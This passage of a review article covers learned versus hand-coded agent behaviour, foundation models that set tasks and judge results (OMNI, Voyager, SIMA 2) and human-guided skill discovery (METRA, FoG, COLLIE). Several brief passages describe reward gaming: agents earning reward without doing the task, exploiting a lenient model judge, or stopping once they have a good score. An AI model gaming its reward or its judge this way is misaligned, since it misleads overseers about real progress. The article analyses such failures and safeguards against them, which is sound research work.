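| Safety limits | Limits on joint movement and penalties for dangerous motions |

The stepping motion used in 2020 involved substantial design work. It fixed the basic rhythm at 1.25 cycles per second, a value taken from an engineered controller, and the robot learned only to trot. NetHack's learned agents also relied on design choices. Kakao Brain, whose entry was the best of those trained entirely by reinforcement learning, grouped the game's commands into categories and gave five of the harder character types their own rewards.

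Brooks is right that people still do much of the work, but learning can change how much they do and what kind. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that a person who understands the method needs about two days to design and tune the reward for walking, compared with months for an engineered controller. The policy for getting up took about a week, largely because it was hard to express safety concerns, such as violent impacts and damage to fragile parts, as penalties. These estimates exclude the work of building the simulator.

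Learned behaviour can also beat hand-coded behaviour when we count all the resources each one uses, as Brooks wants. ANYmal's 2019 network used about 0.1% of the robot's onboard computing power, while earlier controllers often needed a hundred times as much computation. In NetHack, by contrast, Kakao Brain's policies each trained for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors and still lost to programs that needed no training.

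### What predicts the winner

Fast simulation is necessary for this kind of learning, but it does not determine whether learned behaviour beats hand-coded behaviour. Hwangbo and colleagues could simulate ANYmal about a thousand times faster than real time, and Kakao Brain's system processed 100,000 frames of NetHack per second, so both had plenty of practice available.

Walking has a clearer reward than NetHack, which explains more of the difference between them. A walking robot can compare its speed with the commanded speed at every moment. NetHack's score rises with kills, gold and depth, but a higher score does not always bring the player closer to winning. Some competition entries, both learned and hand-coded, stopped playing once they had a good score or stayed on the safe upper levels, where they often starved.

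Task length also matters. ANYmal's walking policy trained in six-second episodes, so a fall came at most six seconds after its cause. In NetHack, a decision about food or equipment may matter thousands of moves later, and a learning agent has to connect the decision to its consequence. Hand-written strategies avoid this problem because the programmer has already made that connection.

Learned behaviour handles rare events better than hand-coded behaviour only if the designers can make those events common in training. A simulator can push a robot or change the friction under its feet as often as necessary. But in NetHack, an agent must play well for a long time to reach the later dangers, so an agent that dies early never practises them. Hand-coded behaviour can still cover these dangers, because a programmer can write a rule for a monster that no agent has met.

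Whether people can explain how they do the task also matters. NetHack players have written down a lot of strategy, but nobody can list the forces that keep an animal upright on wet moss. This test is unreliable by itself, since people had also written a lot about chess before search overtook that knowledge. Two contests can't establish a general rule, but together these features explain why learned behaviour beat hand-coded behaviour on rough ground and lost to it in NetHack.

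A designer could divide a task between learned and hand-coded behaviour. A fruit-sorting arm could learn how to grip a soft banana, where the forces are hard to describe, and follow a written rule that bananas go in the basket. RAPH similarly learned to fight and followed rules for everything else. AutoAscend fought by hand-written rules, but its developers suggested using reinforcement learning to improve its choice of attacks.

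A system that relies partly on hand-coded skills needs a way to handle situations those skills don't cover. Cupiał and colleagues tested this by removing whole groups of skills from their NetHack library. Models that could also use individual game commands generally lost less performance than those restricted to the remaining skills. They could work through an unexpected situation one command at a time, then return to using skills.

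## What changes when a foundation model sets the tasks and judges the results?

NetHack has a score, though it is a poor guide to winning. Many other open worlds, such as Minecraft or a kitchen, have no built-in goal or score. An agent that keeps learning in such a place needs a supply of tasks and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. People can't hand-write tasks they haven't thought of, or the success checks for them.

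Learning progress only helps an agent avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. The fruit-sorting arm could make progress at placing a banana 10 cm from the edge of the table, then 11 cm, then 12 cm, and never run out of learnable tasks, though almost all of them would be pointless. Researchers had tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents could satisfy the formulas with trivial variations.

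People write a great deal about what they find worthwhile or dull, so a foundation model trained on that writing may be able to predict which tasks a person would consider worth learning. It may also be able to write a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, or judge the attempt from a video.

### Filtering out boring tasks

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, combined learning progress with a language model's opinion. Their system regularly tests the agent on every task and gives task $i$ a weight $w_i$ based on how much its success rate has changed. The system then tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others people would find interesting. The probability of practising task $i$ is

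$$P(i) = \frac{w_i\, m_i}{\sum_j w_j\, m_j}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the language model calls the task interesting and 0.001 if it calls the task boring. Suppose the arm is improving equally fast at opening a drawer and at nine banana placements that differ by a centimetre. Learning progress alone would give the drawer 10% of the practice. If the language model marks the nine placements as boring, the drawer gets 99%.

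Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as collecting wood three times. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, so an agent choosing tasks at random would waste 91% of its practice on them. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made up of one to five instructions.

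The third test took place in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. Here GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the success checks. For "pick up an apple, then put it down", the check requires a state in which the agent holds the apple, followed by one in which it doesn't. The median numbers of tasks learned were:

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
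| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate reached 20% in the first two environments or 60% in the kitchen. OMNI's agents even learned more of Crafter's boring tasks, though they seldom practised them, presumably because collecting wood three times takes little more skill than collecting it once.

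The language model's choices in Crafter and BabyAI worked almost as well as those of an idealised judge built for comparison. However, the researchers had made the boring tasks out of the interesting ones, so Crafter mostly tested whether the model could spot repetition, which is easier than deciding which of two quite different skills is more worthwhile. The kitchen comparison also favours OMNI, because the researchers tested each method only on tasks that had already come up in training. The other two methods got randomly assembled tasks, which could require up to ten states in sequence. GPT-4 clearly proposed a larger number of learnable tasks, but that does not show that they were more interesting.

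Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. They suggest correcting the model with further human feedback.

### Writing whole environments as code

OMNI's kitchen was fixed, and only the tasks in it changed. POET and the regret-based methods did change the environment, but only by adjusting features that people had chosen in advance. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed much of this restriction by having a language model write environments as Python programs for an existing physics simulator. The system repeats these steps:

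1. A language model reads a sample of similar past tasks, including failures, and describes a new one in words.
2. A language model turns the description into code that places the objects, moves them, calculates the reward and ends the episode. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
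4. A simulated wheeled robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
5. A separate piece of code checks for success. If the robot failed, the system can revise the environment and try again. The task then enters the archive as solved or failed.

Separating the reward from the success check gives some protection against an agent that earns reward without doing the task. For "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and regular leg movements, while the check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the check. But a language model writes both, so both could contain the same mistake about the task.

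In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After they learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system generated a bridge with both, and one robot learned to cross it. When a robot could not push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks. Fifty people reviewed results from the system and agreed with its success checks 72.7% of the time. The system uses those checks to choose which tasks to build on.

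Faldor and colleagues also tested the system without the archive and, separately, without the request for interesting tasks. Both versions generated a less diverse set of tasks. This comparison did not train the robots and assumed that they solved every task. A second comparison trained robots and counted the suitable new tasks they solved. The full system did better again, but a task counted only if a foundation model rated it interesting, which favours the full system because it had already filtered its tasks for interest.

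Each robot in *OMNI-EPIC* specialises in one task, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that its skills transfer. The experiments show that a language model can supply suitable training worlds, but they do not yet show that these worlds produce a more capable general agent.

### Skills stored as programs

The Minecraft agent Voyager also represents its behaviours as code. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained no neural networks for *Voyager*. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's surroundings, inventory and past successes, then writes a JavaScript program to carry it out. After the program runs in the game, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and reports of problems such as a shortage of planks. A second copy of GPT-4 decides whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

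Voyager stores successful programs in a library, indexed by descriptions of what they do. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs, which it can use as parts of a new one. Since a new skill doesn't overwrite an old one, the library avoids the forgetting seen in SelMo's robots.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the study. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

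| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order of tasks | 93% fewer items |
| No check by the second GPT-4 | 73% fewer items |
| No skill library | Discovery tended to level off in the later stages |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items |

The first result is so large partly because many Minecraft tasks are impossible without tools made in earlier ones. A human-designed sequence that followed this order also did worse than GPT-4's. It could not adapt to the agent's location, whereas GPT-4 could suggest collecting cactus when the agent was in a desert.

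The library helped when the agent started again in a new world with no belongings. Voyager completed each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in all three attempts. Without the library, it still succeeded in almost all attempts but took longer. A golden sword, for example, took 30 rounds of prompting instead of 18. GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft, so the library mostly saved the agent from working out the same things again.

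GPT-4 made errors both in setting tasks and in judging results. It sometimes set impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. As a judge, it once failed to recognise that the agent had beaten a spider when the agent had spider string in its inventory. Voyager also avoided the problem of perception because it received the game state as text, and it moved using ready-made commands.

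A 2026 successor casts doubt on whether a separate task setter is necessary. In Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, three agents explore separate copies of a Minecraft world and each chooses its own goal every morning of game time. At the end of the day, they write down lessons and programs, which the others can use. The researchers compared this with a version of Voyager that they had rebuilt for the same world and language model. They ran 30 agents of each kind for 30 game days:

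| System | Agents that made diamond tools | Agents that obtained obsidian | Average deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, rebuilt | 1 | 0 | 228.9 |
| Agents with no stored knowledge | 16 | 0 | 27.9 |
| OpenKAGE | 24 | 6 | 16.2 |

Even agents that set their own goals and kept no lasting knowledge got further than the rebuilt Voyager. Most of the rebuilt Voyager's deaths repeated an earlier one, with the same cause in nearly the same place. The original Voyager used different models and a different interface, so the comparison does not assess it, and all the runs took place in one world. But the results suggest that a current language model can choose sensible goals while acting, and that remembering what went wrong may matter more than having a second model assign tasks.

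Sharing knowledge probably helped with the hardest steps. When Yuan and colleagues switched sharing off, two agents obtained obsidian instead of six. These numbers are too small to show how much of the difference came from sharing, but between 62% and 65% of the stored programs that agents ran were written by another agent.

### Teaching a language model to play

Programs that read a game's internal state do not work in most commercial games, or in a kitchen. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built an agent at Google DeepMind that sees only the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's foundation model, and trained it in stages:

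1. People played 3D games and described what they were doing. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions while another controlled the character, so every instruction came before the actions it led to.
2. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings.
3. The agent learned to reproduce the players' actions from the images and instructions. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that it would keep its general abilities.
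4. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning. Each task had a starting point, an instruction and a program that verified success. Most tasks came from people, and the researchers removed those that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

SIMA 2 therefore had extensive human guidance before it began to teach itself. In its training games, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and in many of them almost as often as experienced human players.

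Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the same environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, although the researchers had worked on prompts to help them. A foundation model can know what an object such as a campfire is for without being able to walk up to it. The training also lowered scores on other tests. SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test.

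### Games outside the training set

The researchers kept Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of the training described above. In Minecraft, they tested 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, with 15 variations of the starting world for each. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The agent could fail many attempts at a type and still complete others, so 26 of 50 types is not a 52% success rate.

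To judge how hard the tasks were, the researchers recruited people who had played video games but neither of these two. On their first attempts, with written instructions for the controls, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. These low scores suggest that the games are hard for any newcomer, but they are a weak basis for comparing people with SIMA 2, because people mostly failed by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by searching in the wrong places. People also improved so quickly that they no longer counted as newcomers after two or three tasks.

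The web contains so much about Minecraft that Gemini had learned about the game before SIMA 2 played it. ASKA is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game, because it only became available in June 2024. However, it shares gathering, building, crafting and combat with the training games. SIMA 2 carried these skills over to new menus and scenery, which SIMA 1 rarely could, but it still failed often enough to need practice in the new game.

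### A loop of task setter, agent and judge

The SIMA Team had its agent practise with two more Gemini models in place of human players and hand-written checks. The first watches the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from where it is. The second watches a video of the agent's attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers train the agent on the scored attempts, and the improved agent then collects more.

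They first tested the judging part of this loop in ASKA, using a fixed list of tasks such as picking up sticks or opening a workshop's menu. At the start, SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game.

These scores came from the same judge that had trained the agent. If Gemini wrongly scored standing near a dark campfire as putting it out, the agent could learn to stand near dark campfires and its score would still rise. The rubric favoured direct action, so the human players may also have lost points for looking around. The agent visibly learned new behaviour, including how to extinguish a campfire, so the improvement was probably partly real. But the size of the improvement, and the claim that the agent outperformed humans, depend on the judge's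 scoring.

In the next experiment, Gemini also set the tasks. The researchers told it to focus on skills that help a player advance, and gave it the judge's results so that it could return to the agent's weak points. SIMA 2 could not use ASKA's crafting menu at first, and the task setter made it practise until it could.

The researchers then tested the agent on ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings a player has to unlock. The trained agent built a shelter within an hour, while the original SIMA 2 stopped much earlier in the sequence. This is stronger evidence than the scores on the fixed list, because the agent can't build a shelter without obtaining the materials and placing the building, however favourably a judge scores the attempt.

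People gave the instructions during this test, however, so it shows that the agent could carry out the steps, not that it could plan them. It also doesn't show how much Gemini's choice of tasks contributed. The researchers compared the trained agent only with SIMA 1 and the original SIMA 2, neither of which had practised in ASKA. An agent that practised there on randomly chosen tasks might have improved as well. OMNI and Voyager both included comparisons with randomly chosen tasks.

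### Practising in generated worlds

The loop doesn't need access to a game's code, so it can run in a world without any, such as one generated by the world model Genie 3. Genie 3 creates a scene from a text description or an image, then generates each new frame in response to the player's keyboard and mouse. It simulates the world itself, whereas *OMNI-EPIC* writes programs for a separate physics simulator. This gives the agent a practically unlimited supply of places to practise.

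The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on tasks in realistic urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones, so some of what the agent learned transferred to a kind of scene it had not trained in.

Most of the tasks involved little more than finding something and going to it, though. Gemini is again the only judge the researchers describe for these worlds, and a generated world has no record of object positions for a program to check instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that learned world models can also produce events that look plausible but would not happen in the environment they model. An agent that practised picking up fruit in such a world might learn a grip that works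 only there.

### Two places to steer

People can influence what the agent learns in this kind of loop through ordinary writing, such as the task setter's prompt, which affects what the agent practises. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 that the goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends Voyager with images, points out that the prompt also concentrates on collecting resources from wood to diamond, so Voyager's progress through those resources was partly a result of what people had asked for. The SIMA Team likewise steered practice in ASKA towards crafting and building by changing a prompt, without writing a new reward function.

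The judge's rubric affects how the agent does a task. The researchers collected pairs of attempts that people had compared, then adjusted the rubric's wording until Gemini's scores matched people's preferences. The agent learned a rule against unnecessary actions this way. For a fruit-sorting arm, the task-setting prompt could ask for practice with soft fruit, and the rubric could take off points for bruises.

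The calibration used a small set of recordings, so it is only a guide to attempts that resemble them. As the agent improves, it may behave in ways the recordings don't cover. An error in the rubric can also affect the choice of tasks, because the task setter relies on the judge's results. If the judge wrongly passes bruised bananas, those results won't show the task setter that the agent needs more practice with them.

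People can also take over either role. Voyager could not see the structures it was building in Minecraft, so people looked at them and told it what to correct. In other trials, they divided a large building project into steps and assigned them one at a time. With this help, Voyager built a house and a portal. These demonstrations did not include measured comparisons, and the experiments with SIMA 2 did not compare different prompts or rubrics. People can therefore steer an agent through the choice of tasks or the judging of results, but it is unclear how much control this gives them.

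### Later tests and larger worlds

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) examines whether self-improvement works across many games. It places agents in video games without an assigned task, demonstrations or outside knowledge of the game, lets them train, and then tests them on 500 tasks. It adapts several current self-improvement methods, and none raised performance consistently across all the games. The results in ASKA came from a single game and an agent that had already learned from many hours of human play, so this finding doesn't contradict them, but it does suggest that the loop may need that prior learning.

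Newer work also separates practice from testing more strictly. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent practises household tasks in a text-based world and is then tested on tasks it never practised. Researchers also continue to automate how environments are made. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists SimWorld Studio, in which a coding agent generates worlds for embodied agents and evolves as well.

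Google DeepMind's next step is to study agents in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003 and run its economy and alliances themselves. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a research programme with the game's developer on continual learning, long-term memory, planning over weeks or years, and interaction among many agents. The research begins in an offline copy of the game and then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change. The researchers would consider bringing agents into the live game only once the agents' abilities are mature.

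SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with long tasks, so EVE would be much harder for it. The results would also be harder to judge. Gemini could score an attempt to put out a campfire from a short video, but a trade agreement in EVE might take months to succeed or fail.

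## Can people choose which skills an agent discovers?

Voyager's task setter assigns one task at a time. In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent instead learns a set of behaviours without an assigned task, and people look for uses afterwards. The basic method doesn't favour the behaviours people want, so researchers have tried to add human preferences during learning.

The policy takes an extra input, $z$, much as a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal. Training should give each value of $z$ its own repeatable behaviour, or skill. Unlike a goal, a value of $z$ has no meaning before training, and the training signal determines which behaviour it produces.

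### Skills that barely differ

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN. It maximises the mutual information between the skill $Z$ and the situations $S$ that the agent visits:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. $H(Z)$ is highest when the agent practises all its skills equally often. $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about which skill is running when the agent's situation is known. Making it small means each skill leads to recognisable situations. In practice, a second network predicts the skill from the situation, and the policy receives more reward when the prediction is good. DIAYN also encourages the policy to act as randomly as possible, so that each skill covers some variation.

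In simulation, this produced skills such as walking and jumping. On several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

However, an agent can also maximise the objective with almost no movement. Suppose the fruit-sorting arm has eight skills and practises them equally, so $H(Z)$ is 3 bits. If each skill holds the gripper still at a slightly different height, the second network can identify every skill, so $H(Z \mid S)$ falls to zero and the arm gets the full 3 bits. Eight skills that carried fruit to different parts of the table would also score 3 bits but are much harder to learn.

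Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, changed what counts as a difference. METRA measures how far apart two situations are by the number of time steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. It learns a map $\phi$ that gives each situation a position, and it treats a skill as a direction on that map. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1$$

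The agent earns more the further it travels in the direction $z$. The limit on the right lets one time step cover at most one unit, so training can't inflate the reward by stretching the map. If $z$ has length 1, the agent can earn at most 1 for a change of pose that takes one step, and up to 200 for a journey of 200 steps.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared DIAYN and METRA on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on an open plane. In one test, DIAYN's skills reached about four squares of the plane, each one unit wide. The averages for METRA imply that its skills reached roughly 2,400.

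METRA's reward doesn't depend on where the agent goes or how it gets there. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated two-legged cheetah trained with METRA flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Flipping over could damage a real robot.

### Traits chosen by the designer

Evolutionary search has its own way of finding varied behaviour, known as quality-diversity search. It stores a collection of separate policies instead of one policy with many skills. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is a well-known example. The designer chooses a performance score and a few measurable traits of behaviour, then divides the range of each trait into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm repeats three steps:

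1. It picks a stored policy and makes small random changes to it.
2. It runs the new policy and measures its traits and score.
3. It finds the grid cell that matches those traits. If the cell is empty, the new policy goes in. Otherwise, the cell keeps whichever policy scores higher.

A slow gait competes only with gaits that share its traits, so a faster gait in another cell cannot replace it.

Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method in 2015 to help a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. Their traits were the proportions of time each leg spent on the ground, and the score was walking speed. Five levels for each leg give $5^6$, or 15,625, cells. Some cells hold gaits that hardly use one particular leg. Such a gait may have little value while the robot is intact, but if that leg breaks, the robot can try stored gaits until it finds one that still works.

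In *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out that researchers have also used the same kind of robot and algorithm with a different trait, the robot's position after three seconds of walking. The resulting collection suits navigation because it contains a way to reach each position. But it needs only one gait per position, and those gaits could all depend on the same leg.

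The designer therefore steers the search by choosing the traits, which determine what differences it preserves among the gaits it discovers. To choose well, the designer has to know in advance whether the robot will need to survive damage or find its way around.

### Traits learned from experience

AURORA, the algorithm that Grillotti and Cully studied, learns its own traits for describing behaviour. For each three-second run of a simulated six-legged robot, it recorded 18 measurements of the joints and body 30 times, or 540 numbers. A grid with 540 dimensions would be unmanageable, so AURORA trains a neural network to compress each record into a short description from which the network can reconstruct the original. It then searches for policies with new descriptions and retrains the network as the collection grows.

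If $\tau$ is the full record and $b$ its description, then

$$H(\tau) = H(b) + H(\tau \mid b)$$

The search increases the variety of descriptions, $H(b)$. Training the network reduces $H(\tau \mid b)$, the information that the descriptions leave out. Together, they lead the robot to move in more varied ways without anyone specifying which ones.

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with searches that used hand-chosen traits for three purposes: moving a robot to different positions, moving it forward with different patterns of leg use, and rolling it onto its back in different ways. For each purpose, the search with the matching traits found the widest variety. But on the other two purposes, that search did no better than AURORA and often did worse. The searches for reaching positions and moving forward never put the robot on its back, while AURORA discovered how to do so by itself.

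Learned traits gave the robot a broader range of behaviour but less variety of any one kind. They also gave people less control over the result, so the robot may learn behaviours its owner has no use for, such as dozens of ways to fall on its back. People still have some control in AURORA because they choose which measurements to record. An earlier version used a picture of the robot at the end of each run, which contained no information about how the robot had got there.

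### Choosing between two clips

People can often recognise a behaviour they want without being able to measure it. One solution is to show them two short clips of the agent and ask which is better. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe how an algorithm turns these answers into a reward function. A network predicts a reward for every step, and the total for clip $i$ is $\hat u_i$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

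$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat u_1}}{e^{\hat u_1} + e^{\hat u_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the person's choices. The agent then learns from the rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to describe in a reward function, by having a person compare video clips of its behaviour. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. The method can fail if the clips are misleading, as when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

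The 900 comparisons produced one skill. The answers all feed into a single reward function, so the agent has no reason to learn several behaviours. Disagreement between people creates another problem. Lin and Brown trained a reward function on data in which one group had contributed ten times as many preferences as the others. Everyone wanted the robot to avoid unsafe areas, but the majority wanted it to stay still and the minority wanted it to run. The learned reward function correctly favoured safe behaviour but rewarded the majority's preferred speed too much. They prove that the learned ranking matches one group's preferences alone once that group's share of the data is large enough.

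### Asking a foundation model to score the scene

Yang and colleagues wanted to guide a whole set of skills without asking people to judge clips. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score $f(s')$ for the situation the agent has just reached:

$$r = f(s')\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

The score is 1 for a desirable situation and a smaller number, $\alpha$, for an undesirable one. If $\alpha = 0$, the agent gets no reward for reaching undesirable situations, however far it travels.

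When the robot reports its position and joint angles as numbers, a language model writes the scoring rule as a short program. For the cheetah, the program checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the robot has only camera images, a person writes two descriptions, such as "the simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "the simulated two-leg robot flips over". CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then picks the description that fits better.

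Among the cheetahs that learned to move around, the one trained with FoG flipped least often, and it covered about as much ground as the one trained with METRA. A cheetah trained with a hand-written reward for running without flipping stayed almost still. However, a simple hand-written rule worked best for keeping a robot out of a forbidden area. A foundation model is therefore most useful when people can describe what they want but struggle to turn it into a formula.

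Yang and colleagues also used FoG to steer a humanoid towards "twisted" postures, a term with no agreed definition. Ten people compared videos of the skills learned with FoG and with METRA, and judged FoG's more twisted 90% of the time. The humanoid trained with FoG still learned to move in different directions.

A strict score can stop an agent from exploring. With $\alpha = 0$, a simulated four-legged robot told not to flip mostly stayed near its starting point and still flipped in up to a fifth of episodes. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 eliminated the flips and greatly increased the area it covered. This suggests a robot may need to pass through some bad situations to learn to avoid them. When Yang and colleagues combined two instructions, asking the cheetah to avoid both flipping and the area on the right, it learned not to flip but still went to the right.

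FoG scores individual situations, so it works poorly for instructions about how to do something. A banana in a basket looks much the same whether a robot arm placed it there gently or dropped it. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring sequences of situations instead. They also trained a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and could influence where it moved, but they found no way to use the resulting skills to do kitchen tasks better.

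### Naming the behaviour

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask people to label clips of an agent's behaviour with a category, such as running or jumping, or mark them as irrelevant. Their system, SRSD, trains a network to predict these labels. It assigns an equal share of the agent's skills to each category and rewards a skill when the network classifies its behaviour as the intended category. Two further rewards encourage exploration and differences between skills, so the agent should learn several ways of running as well as several kinds of behaviour. Because the category is part of the skill input, a user can later choose a skill by its category.

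Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labels use people's time more efficiently than comparisons when there are many behaviours. Suppose half the clips are irrelevant and the rest are evenly divided among four behaviours. A label identifies a relevant behaviour half the time. Under their definition, a comparison is informative about a chosen behaviour only if the first clip shows it and the second doesn't, which happens 11% of the time. With 16 behaviours, this falls to 3%, while labels stay at 50%. Counting pairs in either order would double the comparison percentages, but they would still fall as behaviours were added.

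An experiment with a simulated point moving around a circular room supports the argument. The target behaviours were trips to different sectors of the room. A system based on comparisons began to miss sectors when there were four, while SRSD covered up to 16 fairly evenly.

Hussonnois and colleagues also used 1,400 labels to train each of four simulated robots, which learned behaviours such as running, hopping and backflips. After further training on specific tasks, SRSD's skills generally did better than those from the other methods, including the one based on comparisons, though its advantage over that method was less certain before the further training. The tests gave SRSD an advantage over methods without human guidance, because a program supplied the labels using the same reward functions that later defined the test tasks.

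The researchers themselves gave the only real labels, 400 in about 20 minutes, in the circular room with four target sectors. The agent learned skills similar to those it had learned from simulated labels. The real and simulated labels differed 30% of the time, partly because the researchers accepted paths that ended just outside a sector. On the four robots, making 10% of the simulated labels wrong did little harm, but making more than half wrong severely weakened the skills until they were trained further.

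SRSD deliberately gives up some kinds of diversity. It favours behaviours that people can recognise and have chosen to name, from a list that stays fixed during training. Hussonnois and colleagues consider this desirable because it helps keep agents aligned with people's wishes, but a useful, unfamiliar movement may end up in the "irrelevant" category.

### Making a few labels go further

COLLIE needs far fewer labels because it uses METRA's map to spread each one to similar situations. A labeller marks a clip of 20 time steps as good, neutral or bad. For a new situation $s$, COLLIE measures the distance on the map to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and calculates a weight:

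$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

It then multiplies METRA's reward by $w(s)$. If the distances to the bad, neutral and good examples are 3, 1 and 0, the weight is 1.67. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.33. The agent receives five times as much reward for the same movement near the good example as near the bad one.

The method assumes that situations close together in time are usually about equally desirable. Comparing coordinates may make two robots in the same place seem similar, even if one has fallen over. On METRA's map they can be far apart, because getting up takes many steps. When Luan and colleagues replaced METRA's distances with ordinary distances between measurements, the score on one Ant task fell by about half.

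They used 40 labelled clips for robots whose state was given as numbers and 100 for those that used images. The score below is the number of safe squares the robot's skills reached minus the number of unsafe ones. For the cheetah, which moves along a line, the score counts intervals instead of squares. "Ideal guidance" replaces the labels with a hand-designed weight.

| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Ideal guidance |
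|---|---|---|---|
| Ant stays in the northern quarter | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant stays inside a circle | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant avoids four "holes" | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Cheetah avoids flipping | 187 | 216 | 210 |
| Humanoid avoids four "holes" | 22 | 81 | 75 |

The improvement is largest where most of the world is forbidden, because METRA spreads out in every direction. In the northern quarter task, the share of visited squares that were safe rose from 20% to 97%.

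In the Ant task with four holes, guidance made the skills safer but reduced how much safe ground they covered. The safe share rose from 75% to 91%, but COLLIE's overall score was slightly lower than METRA's. The reported averages imply that METRA's skills reached roughly 1,800 safe squares and COLLIE's only about 1,300. Much of the missing ground lay behind the holes, and even ideal guidance left these areas unexplored. Luan and colleagues explain that METRA rewards travel in a fixed direction, so a skill that has gone around a hole isn't rewarded for turning back into the area behind it.

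Guidance from too few labels can be worse than no guidance. The score on this task fell to 830 with 20 labels and to 766 with 10, well below METRA's score without guidance. In the northern quarter task, by contrast, even 10 labels gave a score of 801, although results varied widely between runs.

A program supplied the labels for nearly all these experiments. In the circle task, Luan and colleagues also asked people to label drawings of the robot's path. Five runs, each with 40 human labels, averaged a score of 361, almost the same as with the program's labels. This is encouraging, but deciding whether a line leaves a circle is much easier than judging whether a robot is walking safely.

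### What the methods ask of people

| Method | What people provide | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Traits to measure and a score | Before training | Six traits for the damaged robot |
| Pairwise comparisons | The better of two clips | During training | About 900 for a backflip |
| FoG | Descriptions of what they want and don't want | Before training | Usually one pair |
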